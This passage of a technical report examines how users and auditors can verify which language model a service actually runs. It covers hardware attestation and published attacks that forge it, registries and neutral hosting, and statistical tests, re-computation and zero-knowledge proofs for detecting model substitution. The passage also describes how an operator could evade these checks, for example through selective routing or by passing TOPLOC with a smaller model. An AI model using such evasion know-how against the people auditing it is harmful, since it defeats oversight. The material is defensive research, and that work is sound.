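Here H is a hash function and s(255) is the chip's root secret. Firmware version v gets a key derived from s(v). To get s(29), the chip hashes the root secret 226 times. Someone who steals s(29) can hash it again to get s(28), but can't reverse the hash to get s(30). If a verifier accepts only version 30 or later, the stolen secret is useless against it. AMD repeats this chain for several layers of firmware, and every layer depends on the root secret staying in the chip.

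### Why a valid signature can't reveal a theft

A verifier checks a signature using only the public key, the attestation and the signature, so the result is the same whether the chip made the signature or someone who stole its private key did. In October 2025, researchers forged an Intel TDX attestation with nonsense measurements, and it still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. This detail comes from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at Ritual, which builds a blockchain on TEEs.

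A stolen attestation key defeats most of the earlier fixes. The thief can sign a fresh nonce, so the attestation looks new, and can sign the value that binds the attestation to the thief's own connection. A key broker that releases weights only to approved machines would also release them to the thief. Receipts fail too, because the thief can vouch for a receipt-signing key that no TEE ever held.

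### Why the GPU can't vouch for itself

Large models run on GPUs, which have their own attestation keys, but a GPU's evidence can't independently establish which model is running because it doesn't identify the weights. The user relies on code in the CPU's TEE to report them. If the CPU's attestation is forged, the GPU's evidence may be genuine and still have no connection to the user's question.

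The researchers who forged the Intel attestation also showed that stolen CPU keys let an attacker defeat NVIDIA's GPU attestation and run AI workloads without TEE protection, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. A service that presents certificates from both Intel and NVIDIA therefore still depends on the Intel one being genuine.

### When the operator owns the building

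Chip makers designed server TEEs mainly for customers who rent machines from a cloud company. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, points out that the customer has to trust whoever hosts the hardware not to attack it physically, while distrusting whoever runs the software that manages the virtual machines. In today's clouds, the two are usually the same company.

A TEE's guarantees exclude physical attacks. That is reasonable for a bank that rents servers, since a large cloud company has little to gain from attacking one customer's machine. It is much less reasonable for model substitution, because an operator with its own data centre may have a motive to cheat, and its staff can open the servers whenever they like. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that an attestation doesn't show whether the building housing the servers prevents such attacks.

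Both major vendors treat attacks on the memory bus, the connection between the processor and its memory, as out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's earlier exclusion unchanged. However, according to *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD released fixes in December 2025 for a different physical attack that it also considered out of scope.

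### What researchers have shown

TEE.fail, published in October 2025 by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted keys from Intel and AMD TEEs using physical access and equipment costing under $1,000. Both vendors called the attack out of scope. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside research, but this is only mildly reassuring because a forged attestation looks like a genuine one.

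The DDRop attack, made public in September 2026, can falsify the measurement that an Intel TDX machine attests to. It requires software control of the server, brief physical access and a device costing under $200. Because the chip itself signs the false measurement, replacing its key wouldn't solve the problem. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) attributes the attack to researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP is more limited, that both vendors consider the attack out of scope, and that a simple software patch isn't feasible.

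Other attacks use only software. Fabricked, which ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April 2026, let a malicious host forge AMD attestations, and AMD issued firmware fixes for three processor generations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD's bulletin, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10. That score understates the risk of model substitution because the scoring system lowers it when an attacker needs administrator rights, which an operator already has on its own machines.

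In May 2026, Shen and Qin reported that an attacker needs only full software control of a server with an EPYC Milan processor, the first generation to support SEV-SNP, to extract the root secret and forge attestations for any firmware version. AMD had replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. But the flaw is in start-up code that AMD can't change after manufacture, so a verifier that still accepts these chips remains vulnerable despite the disclosure.

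The most recent software-only attack, XCA's *Mior* (September 2026), again let a malicious host forge AMD attestations. It appeared after the Fabricked fixes, so a verifier shouldn't assume that firmware with those fixes is also safe against Mior. The verifier needs AMD's guidance on Mior before deciding which firmware versions to accept.

### Which remedies stop whom

How well a remedy works depends on who is cheating. In the table, a remote operator controls a machine's software but can't touch the machine, while an operator with physical access can also open it. The last column covers a chip maker that a government has forced to help forge attestations.

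| Remedy | Remote operator | Operator with physical access | Chip maker under state pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum firmware version | Stops patched attacks, unless the version can be forged | Doesn't stop attacks on the memory bus | No |
| Revoking keys | Only after someone discovers the theft | Only after someone discovers the theft | No |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | No | Reveals the intrusion if an outsider inspects it | No |
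| Hosting by a neutral third party | Yes, if the host controls the firmware and virtual machines | Yes, unless the host helps | No |
| Registry of chips and sites | No | Yes, if an outsider guards the site and signs the entries | Blocks invented chips but not copied keys |
| Attestations from two vendors | Yes, if one vendor's hardware is sound | Makes cheating harder | Yes, if one vendor resists |

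### Newer firmware and revoked keys

Requiring a minimum firmware version is the easiest remedy to introduce, because the attestation already reports the version. *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), a list from the server maker Thomas-Krenn, gives the values that show a processor has the fix for Fabricked. An EPYC 7003 processor should report version 29 or later of the relevant firmware and set a particular mitigation bit.

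However, EPYC 7003 is the Milan family, whose reported version Shen and Qin could forge. A verifier that wants protection from an operator with full control of the software should therefore reject these chips, whatever version they report. On newer chips the version is better evidence, but verifiers have to keep raising the minimum they accept. For example, another AMD bulletin, *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, covers a different flaw that a malicious host could exploit and that also required new firmware.

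Attackers can exploit a flaw before a patch exists. The researchers reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025, and Thomas-Krenn dates the EPYC 7003 fix to mid-December, so anyone who had found the flaw independently could have used it in the meantime. A newly discovered flaw also casts doubt on old receipts. If each receipt records the firmware version, an auditor can later identify the answers that came from vulnerable machines, except on chips that can misreport their version.

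New firmware doesn't fix the weakness behind TEE.fail either. Sakurai says a fix would require changing the memory encryption hardware inside the processor. Intel's older SGX chips for personal computers resisted this class of attack, but Intel discontinued that design, partly because of its performance. Sakurai therefore considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix in 2026.

The manufacturer revokes stolen keys one chip at a time by adding each key to a public list, and verifiers then stop accepting it. But someone has to discover the theft first, and the theft can't be detected from the signatures. Sakurai adds that the manufacturer may take time to act on a report, so whoever manages the machines should be able to withdraw approval independently.

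Some stolen keys can be disabled without revoking them. If AMD raises the firmware version and verifiers require the new version, a key for the old one stops working. Someone with continued physical access could steal the new key, though. If the thief has the root secret, new firmware doesn't help and the chip has to be retired.

### Seals and neutral hosts

A tamper-evident seal shows an inspector that someone has opened a server, but it can't undo the intrusion, and it does nothing against a software attack. *Physical integrity* puts the time needed for the TEE.fail attack at about 15 minutes. If an inspector checks the seals once a month, an operator could steal a key the day after a visit and forge attestations for almost a month before anyone noticed.

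The inspector therefore needs the power to revoke the chip's approval as soon as a seal is broken. The seal must be applied before the operator has been alone with the machine, and an outsider must watch any repair that breaks it. If 1% of 12,500 servers needed such a repair in a given month, outsiders would have to watch 125 repairs.

Moving the machines to another company's building takes physical access away from the operator. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which is distinct from the earlier *Attestable Audits*, recommends this for the machines that run audits. It argues that a party with an incentive to cheat shouldn't have physical access to the machine, even if the TEE's formal guarantees don't depend on who hosts it. The same reasoning applies to the machines that answer users. *Attestable Audit* suggests cloud companies as hosts because they guard their data centres closely and often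 keep the locations secret.

Having a cloud company host the hardware also stops many software attacks if the operator rents only virtual machines, because the cloud company controls the firmware and the software underneath them. This protection disappears if the operator rents whole physical servers and controls all their software. The cloud company also has to be neutral, which is harder to believe if it owns part of the operator or sells the substitute model.

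The user now has to trust the host. *Physical integrity* finds that none of the three largest cloud companies lets outsiders fully verify what runs in its TEEs. Google publishes its start-up firmware as a compiled program, without the source code or a reproducible build. Microsoft has published the source of a comparable layer, but outsiders can't confirm that it matches the running program. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which Schnabl and colleagues used for their prototype, don't encrypt memory, so their security depends by design on Amazon's honesty.

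### Tying a chip to a known site

A neutral host protects users only if they can tell that the machine is in the host's data centre, which an ordinary attestation doesn't show. *Physical integrity* warns that an Intel TDX machine in someone's basement could run Google's published firmware and produce an attestation that looks just like one from Google's data centre. At the time of the post, Microsoft's and Amazon's attestations included evidence that the machine belonged to their clouds, but Google's standard TDX and SEV-SNP attestations didn't.

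Sakurai's TEE Anchor adds this evidence. Every server processor with a TEE has a unique identifier, which the attestation or the manufacturer's certificates contain. The organisation that manages the machine signs a certificate for that identifier. The verifier then makes two checks:

1. It verifies the ordinary attestation and reads the chip's identifier from it.
2. It verifies the organisation's certificate and confirms that it names the same chip.

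Suppose an operator extracts a key from a server in its own laboratory and claims that the server is in a neutral data centre. The forged attestation passes the first check but fails the second, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to a chip that the data centre never registered. The second check added about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's prototype. The organisation can also publish its own list of revoked machines, for example when it sells a server.

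TEE Anchor assumes that the attacker can't physically reach the registered machines, so its protection depends on who signs the registry. If the operator signs certificates for its own servers, they prove only that the servers belong to the party the user is worried about. Meta's public log of authorised hosts, for example, can't show that Meta hasn't tampered with the listed machines. The signer should be a neutral host or an inspector who controls access to the site.

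An attacker could also steal a machine's key before the machine is registered. Sakurai suggests that organisations reset a machine before deployment to remove information that could help forge its attestations. Intel's chips have a factory reset for this. According to *Physical integrity*, the reset also gives the machine a new identifier, so endorsements of the old one no longer apply. The registry can't stop a remote operator who forges attestations through a software flaw on a registered machine, because those attestations have the correct identifier.

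Other designs provide similar evidence in different ways:

- AMD can give a registered cloud company its own attestation keys, so that a signature shows which company's machine made it. Sakurai notes that AMD intends these keys for cloud companies.
- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement lets any owner sign for its machines, but it works only with Intel's TEEs.
- *Proof of Cloud* matches the TEE's attestation with a second one from a security chip whose key the cloud company has certified. Sakurai objects that this adds the security chip's own weaknesses, and cites delays of 300 to 550 milliseconds.
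- A separate project, also called Proof of Cloud, sends people to confirm which provider controls a machine. This doesn't require the provider's signature, but checking every processor in person is slow.

*Physical integrity* found that every TEE-based blockchain network that published a response to TEE.fail and a related attack, WireTap, either already required more than a valid attestation to join or added such a requirement afterwards.

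### Attestations from two vendors

A service could also require evidence from both an Intel and an AMD machine. This helps only if both machines take part in producing the answer, because an attestation covers only the machine that issues it.

Both machines could answer the same question and compare results, so that one uncompromised machine would expose a substitution by the other. This roughly doubles the computation, and the results can match only if the language model's random choices are controlled. It also puts the user's question on two machines, either of which could leak it. *Physical integrity* describes this as a general conflict in TEE networks, where adding machines makes tampering easier to detect but secrets harder to keep.

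Using hardware from two vendors is a real improvement against a remote operator, since Fabricked and Mior forge only AMD attestations. An operator with physical access could use the same technique on both vendors' hardware, since TEE.fail extracted keys from both vendors' TEEs, but it would still have to compromise both machines.

### When a government puts pressure on the chip maker

A chip maker could help someone substitute an unaudited model without opening any server. If it has kept a chip's secret, it can hand over that chip's attestation key. It could also certify a new key for a chip that doesn't exist, and verifiers would accept the certificate because they trust the chip maker's root. To deliver the unaudited model's answers, the chip maker would still need help from the operator or from someone able to divert the user's connection.

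*Physical integrity* raises the possibility that the US government could obtain keys through a national security letter, a demand for records that can forbid the recipient to tell anyone. It says that the government issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023 and that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys, but it calls this part of the argument speculative. A power to demand records doesn't obviously include a power to demand signing keys, and the number of letters issued is little evidence that it does. A government might use other legal powers instead.

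Firmware updates and revocation offer no protection here, because the chip maker controls both. A registry signed by someone else would reject an invented chip, so the chip maker would have to copy a registered chip's key. Using two vendors would help if they answered to different governments, but Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies. This dependence is one reason some in Europe doubt that TEEs can provide digital sovereignty. SC Media lists Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, among the doubters.

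A longer-term answer is hardware that outsiders can inspect. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on open chip designs, including one that recreates its signing key from tiny physical variations in the silicon, so that the key is never stored. Building that chip alone is expected to take four years, according to *Physical integrity*. Until such chips exist, protecting against a coerced manufacturer requires evidence that doesn't depend on trusted hardware.

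### What the hardware still makes difficult

Despite these failures, attestation still narrows the set of people who can substitute a model. Without it, a single engineer might be able to do so by changing a configuration file, and users would have no evidence either way. With up-to-date attestation on sound hardware, the operator needs an unpatched flaw, physical access to a server or help from the chip maker.

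*Kettle* (2026), which describes a system for proving which source code a program came from, calls physical hosts "legible attackers". Investigators at least know whose building the machine was in. A physical attack needs equipment and someone to install it, and may leave a broken seal, a camera recording or a witness. *Physical integrity* argues that this makes such attacks hard to hide in a large cloud company's data centre, where an intruder must get past guards and biometric checks.

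The argument is weaker when the operator owns the data centre, because the guards work for the operator and will let its technicians in. But those technicians could still expose the operator. *Physical integrity* quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential computing before moving to Apple, as saying that one whistleblower could destroy a multibillion-dollar business. The risk of exposure should deter a large cloud company more than a small operator with little reputation to lose.

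Verifiers can make large-scale cheating harder still by recording which chip signs each attestation. If a service spreads connections evenly among 10,000 registered machines, each chip should appear in about 0.01% of connections. If the operator used one stolen key for half of all connections, independent clients who compared their records would soon notice how often that chip appeared.

To hide the same amount of substitution, the operator would have to steal about 5,000 keys. At 15 minutes each, that is 1,250 hours of work, or more than 31 forty-hour weeks for one person, not counting the time to open and reassemble the servers. But an operator who wants to deceive only a few chosen users needs one key, because those users' connections could easily fit within one chip's normal share.

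## Can a substitution be caught without trusting the attestation?

A substitution can often be caught without trusting the attestation, but only in answers that somebody checks. Someone with a stolen key can make a false attestation look genuine, but the key doesn't change which model produces the answers. An auditor can test whether the answers resemble the audited model's, run the computation again, or demand a mathematical proof that the audited model produced them.

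### Testing the answers

M gives every possible answer some probability. Let P_M(y | x) be the probability that M responds to prompt x with text y, and let P(y | x) be the probability that the service does. Cai and colleagues formulate the audit as a test of the hypothesis

H₀: P(y | x) = P_M(y | x) for every prompt x that users might send.

The alternative is that the two differ for some prompts. The test can raise a false alarm by rejecting H₀ for an honest operator, or it can miss a real substitution. Its power is the probability that it catches a substitution when there is one. If the test has low power, the auditor learns little from a negative result.

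An operator who wants to avoid detection can send only a share ρ of requests to another model, M′. The service's answers then follow a mixture:

P(y | x) = (1 − ρ) P_M(y | x) + ρ P_M′(y | x).

If a fraction ρ of answers come from a substitute model, the overall distribution of answers differs from P_M(y | x) by ρ times the difference between the two models. Halving ρ therefore halves the difference to detect, and as a rule of thumb, a test that compares averages then needs four times as many answers. Detecting 10% substitution takes about a hundred times as many answers as detecting full substitution.

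### When the substitute is a compressed copy

A provider could save money by serving M itself with its weights stored in fewer bits. Cai and colleagues generated text with four open models and with 8-bit versions of each, then trained four kinds of classifier on 10,000 samples per version to tell the originals from the copies. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.65%, and guessing would give 50%. In earlier research, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models of one family with about 80%. A classifier trained on generated text can therefore detect a different model, but apparently not a compressed copy of the same one.

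Cai and colleagues also tried a statistical test called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For two answers a and b, let k(a, b) be the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test computes

MMD² = E[k(s, s′)] + E[k(m, m′)] − 2E[k(s, m)],

where s and s′ are answers from the service, m and m′ are answers from M, and E means the average. If both sets come from the same model, answers match across the sets about as often as within them, and the result is close to zero. To find out how large a value chance could produce, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates.

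The test worked best on Llama models with 70 billion parameters. But when an 8-bit version supplied only 20% of the answers, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. On smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when the 8-bit version gave every answer.

Simpler checks also failed. When Cai and colleagues asked models what they were, the models usually named their family or developer, but gave their size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time. On the MMLU benchmark, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit version 77.8%, too close to tell them apart. Comparing answers word for word didn't help either, because even with random sampling turned off, commercial services did not exactly match a local copy of the same model on any of 100 prompts. The token probabilities that some services report are more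 sensitive evidence, but the operator decides whether to report them.

### Honest services also differ

An honest operator can also fail the test of H₀. It may use a different temperature, discourage repeated words or add a default system prompt, any of which changes the answers without changing the weights. A fairer hypothesis is that M produced the answers under one of several acceptable configurations.

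Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test of this broader hypothesis. It uses only the text of the answers and a copy of M:

1. Run M over each answer and calculate how surprising each token is. The surprise is −log q, where q is the probability that M gives to the token.
2. Subtract the surprise that M would expect on average, add up the differences over the whole answer, and divide by their standard deviation. The resulting score, z, should usually be near zero for M's own answers.
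3. Find the single temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up closest to zero. This removes most of the effect of settings that change every answer.
4. Count the answers that still score above 3, and raise an alarm if there are too many.

Changed settings tend to shift all the answers a little, while a substitute model gives some answers that M would be very unlikely to write. The test relies on this difference. If z followed a bell curve exactly, an average of about 0.27 in every 200 honest answers would score above 3. Real text is less regular, so Mei and colleagues ran M under 16 to 19 acceptable configurations and set the limit on such answers high enough for all of them to pass. The limits were between 5 and 8 answers in 200.

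The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints (separate installations of a model) classed as honest, which served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, its power (the chance of detecting the substitution) was at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and setting. In the settings where the two tests were compared, the MMD test had no power once it had to allow for the same variation in honest serving. One audit cost less than $0.16 in service charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU.

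The results depended heavily on the substitute. The table shows the power of a 200-request audit of Qwen3.8-27B, with answers of up to 400 tokens.

| Substitute | 5% of answers substituted | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
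| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows are for the same model, so how an operator serves a substitute can matter as much as which substitute it chooses. Mei and colleagues created these substitutions themselves, by mixing real answers from the substitutes with answers that they generated from M. The figures therefore measure what the test can detect, not how often operators cheat.

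The result also depends on which configurations the auditor accepts. When the researchers left out settings that discourage repetition, the test wrongly flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits with short answers. An auditor who approved only one configuration would want a narrower list, but would then need to know the operator's exact settings. The auditor also needs M's weights, so an ordinary customer can't run this test on a secret model.

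### Testing coding agents

*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents, which are AI systems that read, edit and run code. Its list of acceptable configurations, called a deployment contract, covers settings such as the system prompt, the reasoning mode and the number of bits per weight.

The auditor first runs M on coding tasks under each configuration. The auditor then gives the service similar tasks and compares several kinds of evidence, including how the agent alternates between editing and testing, how many calls it makes, and how it answers separate probe questions. For each configuration g, the method combines the evidence into a p-value, p_g, which is small when M under that configuration would rarely behave this way. It rejects the operator's claim only if

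max p_g ≤ 0.05,

where the maximum is over all configurations in the contract. A single acceptable configuration therefore has to explain all the evidence. If each kind of evidence could use a different configuration, a substitute might pass because one explained its coding behaviour and another its probe answers.

When Lu and colleagues tested honest audits of Qwen3.5-27B against only its default configuration, they falsely flagged 68.6% as substitutions. Testing against the whole contract, which allows for honest variation, reduced that rate to 1.4%. The default-only test also became less reliable as the audit grew, because a larger sample makes harmless differences easier to detect.

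Across 18 experimental settings, CertClaim ranked a randomly chosen substitute as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest service about 99% of the time. None of six earlier methods exceeded 77%. CertClaim's measured false-alarm rate reached 7.1% in one setting, above its 5% limit, but Lu and colleagues count the limit as met in all 18 settings because their criterion allows for sampling error. When a service sent a quarter of its traffic to a substitute, CertClaim caught it with one batch of tasks in 71% to 100% of audits, depending on the model. Substitutes made by blending M's weights with those of a closely related model were harder to detect.

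CertClaim can test models with secret weights, because the auditor can collect reference answers from M through the developer's own service. This works if the suspect is a reseller, but if the suspect is the developer, the reference answers may also come from M′. In that case, the auditor should collect them while examining M, before the operator can substitute another model.

### Whose answers to test

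Suppose that an operator substitutes 1% of answers at random and that an auditor can recognise half of the substituted ones. Each sampled answer then has a 0.5% chance of exposing the operator, and the chance that 500 samples include at least one recognisable substitution is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.5)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%.

This calculation ignores false alarms. If the same method also flags 1% of M's own answers, the auditor should expect about 5 flags in 500 answers from an honest operator and 7.5 from the dishonest one. If the auditor accuses an operator only after at least ten flags, an honest operator has about a 3% chance of being falsely accused, but the chance of catching the dishonest one falls from 92% to about 22%.

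The calculation also assumes that every answer is equally likely to be a substitute. With selective routing, the auditor's own account may never receive a substitute answer, however many questions the auditor asks. But if M′ always serves the same 1% of users, collecting one answer from each of 500 randomly chosen users brings the chance of detection back to 92%, again ignoring false alarms.

The samples therefore have to come from real users' traffic, and any extra questions the auditor sends should look like that traffic. Lu and colleagues gave a simple text classifier ten leaked audits, then tested whether it could recognise new ones while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary requests. It recognised at least 99.6% of audits made from invented coding tasks. When the audits used real issues from the same software projects as the ordinary requests, it recognised at most 1.1%, which is close to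 chance.

Real conversations are private, so users have to agree to share them with the auditor. A user could also invent an answer to discredit the operator, which a receipt signed with the operator's ordinary key prevents. The receipt gives the auditor a reliable sample to test, though it doesn't prove which model answered.

### Running the computation again

In re-computation, the auditor runs M on the same input and compares the result with what the operator delivered, so the check doesn't depend on recognising a model's style.

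The operator first has to commit to the input, weights and output of every answer by sending hashes of them. The auditor must choose which answers to check only after that, because an operator that knew the choice in advance could use M for those answers alone. The user's software also has to confirm that the committed output matches the text it received. Otherwise, the operator could commit to M's answer and send the user a different answer.

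If re-computation detects every substituted answer and 1% of answers are substituted, checking 500 random answers will catch at least one substitution with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. Checking is also faster than generating the answers, because a model generates one token at a time, while the auditor already has the complete answer and can process all its tokens together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual gain in throughput at three to five times. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes training a model partly on untrusted computers, reports checks up to 100 times faster than generation. That project checks random batches of work, rewards valid ones and penalises invalid ones. The computers' owners don't know which batches it will check, so they have a reason to do all the work honestly.

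AFTUNE, the system proposed in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, reduces the work further by re-running only part of the model. It divides the model's layers into blocks. While answering, the operator saves the numbers that pass from each block to the next and sends the client their hashes. The client later picks a block, and a TEE checks the saved numbers against the hashes, runs that block again and compares the result. Because each block's output is the next block's input, the blocks together cover the whole computation.

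As with AttestLLM's sampled layers, checking any one block should reveal a replaced model, but detecting a smaller change takes more checks. If 100 of 1,000 recorded blocks are wrong and the client checks ten at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong block is about 65%.

### Why honest results don't match exactly

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change a result. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds this to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding this to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

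The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on its design and how busy it is, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and produced 80 different outputs. An auditor who demanded an exact match would accuse honest operators, so the comparison needs a tolerance, but a substitute model can pass if the tolerance is too wide.

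*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal values instead of its words. Every 32 tokens, the operator records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer, because rounding disturbs large values least, and encodes them in 258 bytes. The verifier recalculates the values and counts how many differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size. It also checks that the finer differences stay within set limits.

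Ong and colleagues set TOPLOC's limit at 38 mismatches out of 128. Honest runs on different GPUs and software produced at most 28. Adding a hidden system prompt, even a short instruction to praise tacos, produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. TOPLOC classified every case in these tests correctly, but the researchers warn that small edits to the weights or prompt would be harder to detect. The margin was also small when they compared 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model. Users might also search for prompts that make an honest computation fail the check.

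A more basic weakness is that TOPLOC doesn't check which model generated the text. An operator can generate the answer with a small model, run M once over the finished text and submit M's internal values. Those values are genuine, so the check passes. The operator still has to run M, but avoids the slower process of generating text with it.

### Using the same random numbers

Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by checking how the model chose each word. Many systems choose a token by giving each candidate i a score ℓᵢ, adding a random number gᵢ multiplied by the temperature T, and taking the candidate with the highest total:

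chosen token = the i with the largest ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ.

The random numbers come from a seed, so a verifier that has the seed can generate the same numbers and work out which token M should have produced.

Suppose that T is 1, that M scores "yes" at 2.0 and "no" at 1.8, and that the random numbers are 0.1 and 0.5. The totals are 2.1 and 2.3, so M outputs "no". On the verifier's machine, rounding might change the scores to 2.01 and 1.79, which makes the totals 2.11 and 2.29, and the choice is still "no". If the operator's answer contains "yes", the gap of 0.18 counts as evidence against it. Rounding alone should change the choice only when the two totals are very close.

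In tests of honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest runs on approved hardware. This comparison separated a 4-bit version from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. The operator sends only the answer and the seed. The operator must not be able to choose the seed after seeing the text, so either the client supplies it or the operator commits to it in advance.

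Subtler changes took more text to detect, usually 1,000 to 5,000 tokens for compressing a model's working memory to 8 bits. On one model, the method's simplest version missed a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1 when the honest runs came from different kinds of GPU. Honest runs on one software package also produced differences about as large as those from compressing the working memory. The auditor therefore has to decide which serving software is acceptable before setting the tolerance.

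AFTUNE tested the risk of a loose tolerance by searching for small changes to the model's internal values that would alter the answer. With 16-bit numbers, such changes were often no larger than ordinary rounding errors, so no tolerance could reliably separate the two. With 32-bit numbers, rounding errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller and the changes stood out. The paper therefore recommends at least 32 bits for checking answers, which doubles the memory each number takes. It also notes that an operator would rarely have time to calculate such a change while a user waits.

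### Who runs it again?

An auditor can check an answer by re-computing it, without trusting the machine that produced it, but still has to trust the machine that repeats the computation. AFTUNE runs its checks in a TEE on the operator's side because the client isn't allowed to see the weights. An operator that can forge that TEE's attestations can also forge the check's result.

An auditor with a copy of M can avoid this by running the check on its own computer. If the operator won't hand over the weights, a neutral host can run the TEE instead. AFTUNE makes this easier because each block fits in an ordinary processor's TEE, so the host doesn't need protected GPUs. A few checking machines are also easier to guard than the thousands that answer users.

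### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator prove that it did a computation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. For a language model, the statement to prove is:

There are weights W such that commit(W) = c, and running the model with W on input x gives output y.

The user knows x, y and c, where c is a commitment to the weights that works much like a hash of them. The proof convinces the user that the operator used weights matching c but reveals nothing else about them.

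The auditor has to sign c, and the user's software has to check that the c in the proof matches the signed one, as with the hash in an attestation. The statement being proved also has to cover the temperature and random seed. Otherwise the proof may show that M calculated the probabilities for an answer but not that the words were sampled from those probabilities.

Anyone can check the proof without having access to the weights or trusting a TEE or chip maker, but producing it takes a lot of computation. Most of these systems have to rewrite the model as a long list of simple arithmetic steps. According to Ong and colleagues, this restricts which functions the model can use, can make its answers worse, and rules out the fast software that operators normally use. If the rewritten model behaves differently, the auditor has to test that version too.

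The published computing times come from systems of 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may be faster. Karvonen and colleagues report about 2,646 seconds of proving time per token for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 61 days. They also report that a different system, zkLLM, took 986 seconds to make the commitments and 803 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. Ong and colleagues give the same two numbers but describe the 803 seconds as the time to check the proof.

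Both papers multiply these times by 2,000 to estimate the total time for a long answer, and get about 23 days and 18 days. These estimates may be too high, because a commitment to fixed weights should only need to be calculated once, and the estimates assume a separate proof for every token. A proof that covered the finished answer in one pass, as re-computation does, might take much less time. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) still considers the overhead prohibitive for large models.

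Random checks would reduce the load. After the operator has committed to its answers, the auditor could ask for a proof of one token in each of 500 answers. At 803 seconds per proof, this would take about 4.6 days on one such system. But one token is weak evidence, because M and a similar model often choose the same token.

### When the hardware or the verifier fails

Which check helps depends on whether the attestation is forged or the approval is false.

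| Check | If someone has stolen the attestation key | If the approved list contains M′ |
|---|---|---|
| Testing answers against the auditor's copy of M | Can detect the substitution, with some errors | Can detect it, with some errors |
| Re-running on the auditor's computer with its copy of M | Detects differences larger than the tolerance | Detects differences larger than the tolerance |
| Re-running in a TEE | Works only if that TEE is sound | Misses it if the check relies on the same list |
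| Zero-knowledge proof | Detects it if the client has the right commitment | Misses it unless the commitment comes from the auditor |

The right-hand column shows that a proof can be mathematically valid and still concern the wrong model. Testing the service's answers is much less precise, but it can expose this error because it compares the service with the model the auditor examined. If the auditor is dishonest, none of these checks helps until someone else examines M.

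The tests that take less compute can also help the auditor decide where to use those that take more. Suppose a test flags 20 of 2,000 donated answers. Re-running those 20 would show whether the flags were false alarms, if the operator had already committed to the answers and seeds. The auditor should also re-run some random answers that the test didn't flag, because a compressed copy of M may produce nothing unusual.

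### Answers that nobody submits

Each of these checks can test only answers that someone submits. If the auditor draws samples from the operator's log, the operator can leave out everything that M′ generated. Samples from users avoid that problem, but they cover only the users who take part. Neither source includes answers from an undeclared machine that serves one executive.

Even if users would cooperate, an auditor who samples their conversations at random will probably miss a substitution that affects only a few of them. Suppose a service has a million users, the unaudited model M′ answers ten of them, and the auditor collects conversations from 500 users at random. The chance that the sample includes any of the ten is about 0.5%. If those ten wanted M′ and refuse to share their conversations, the chance is zero.
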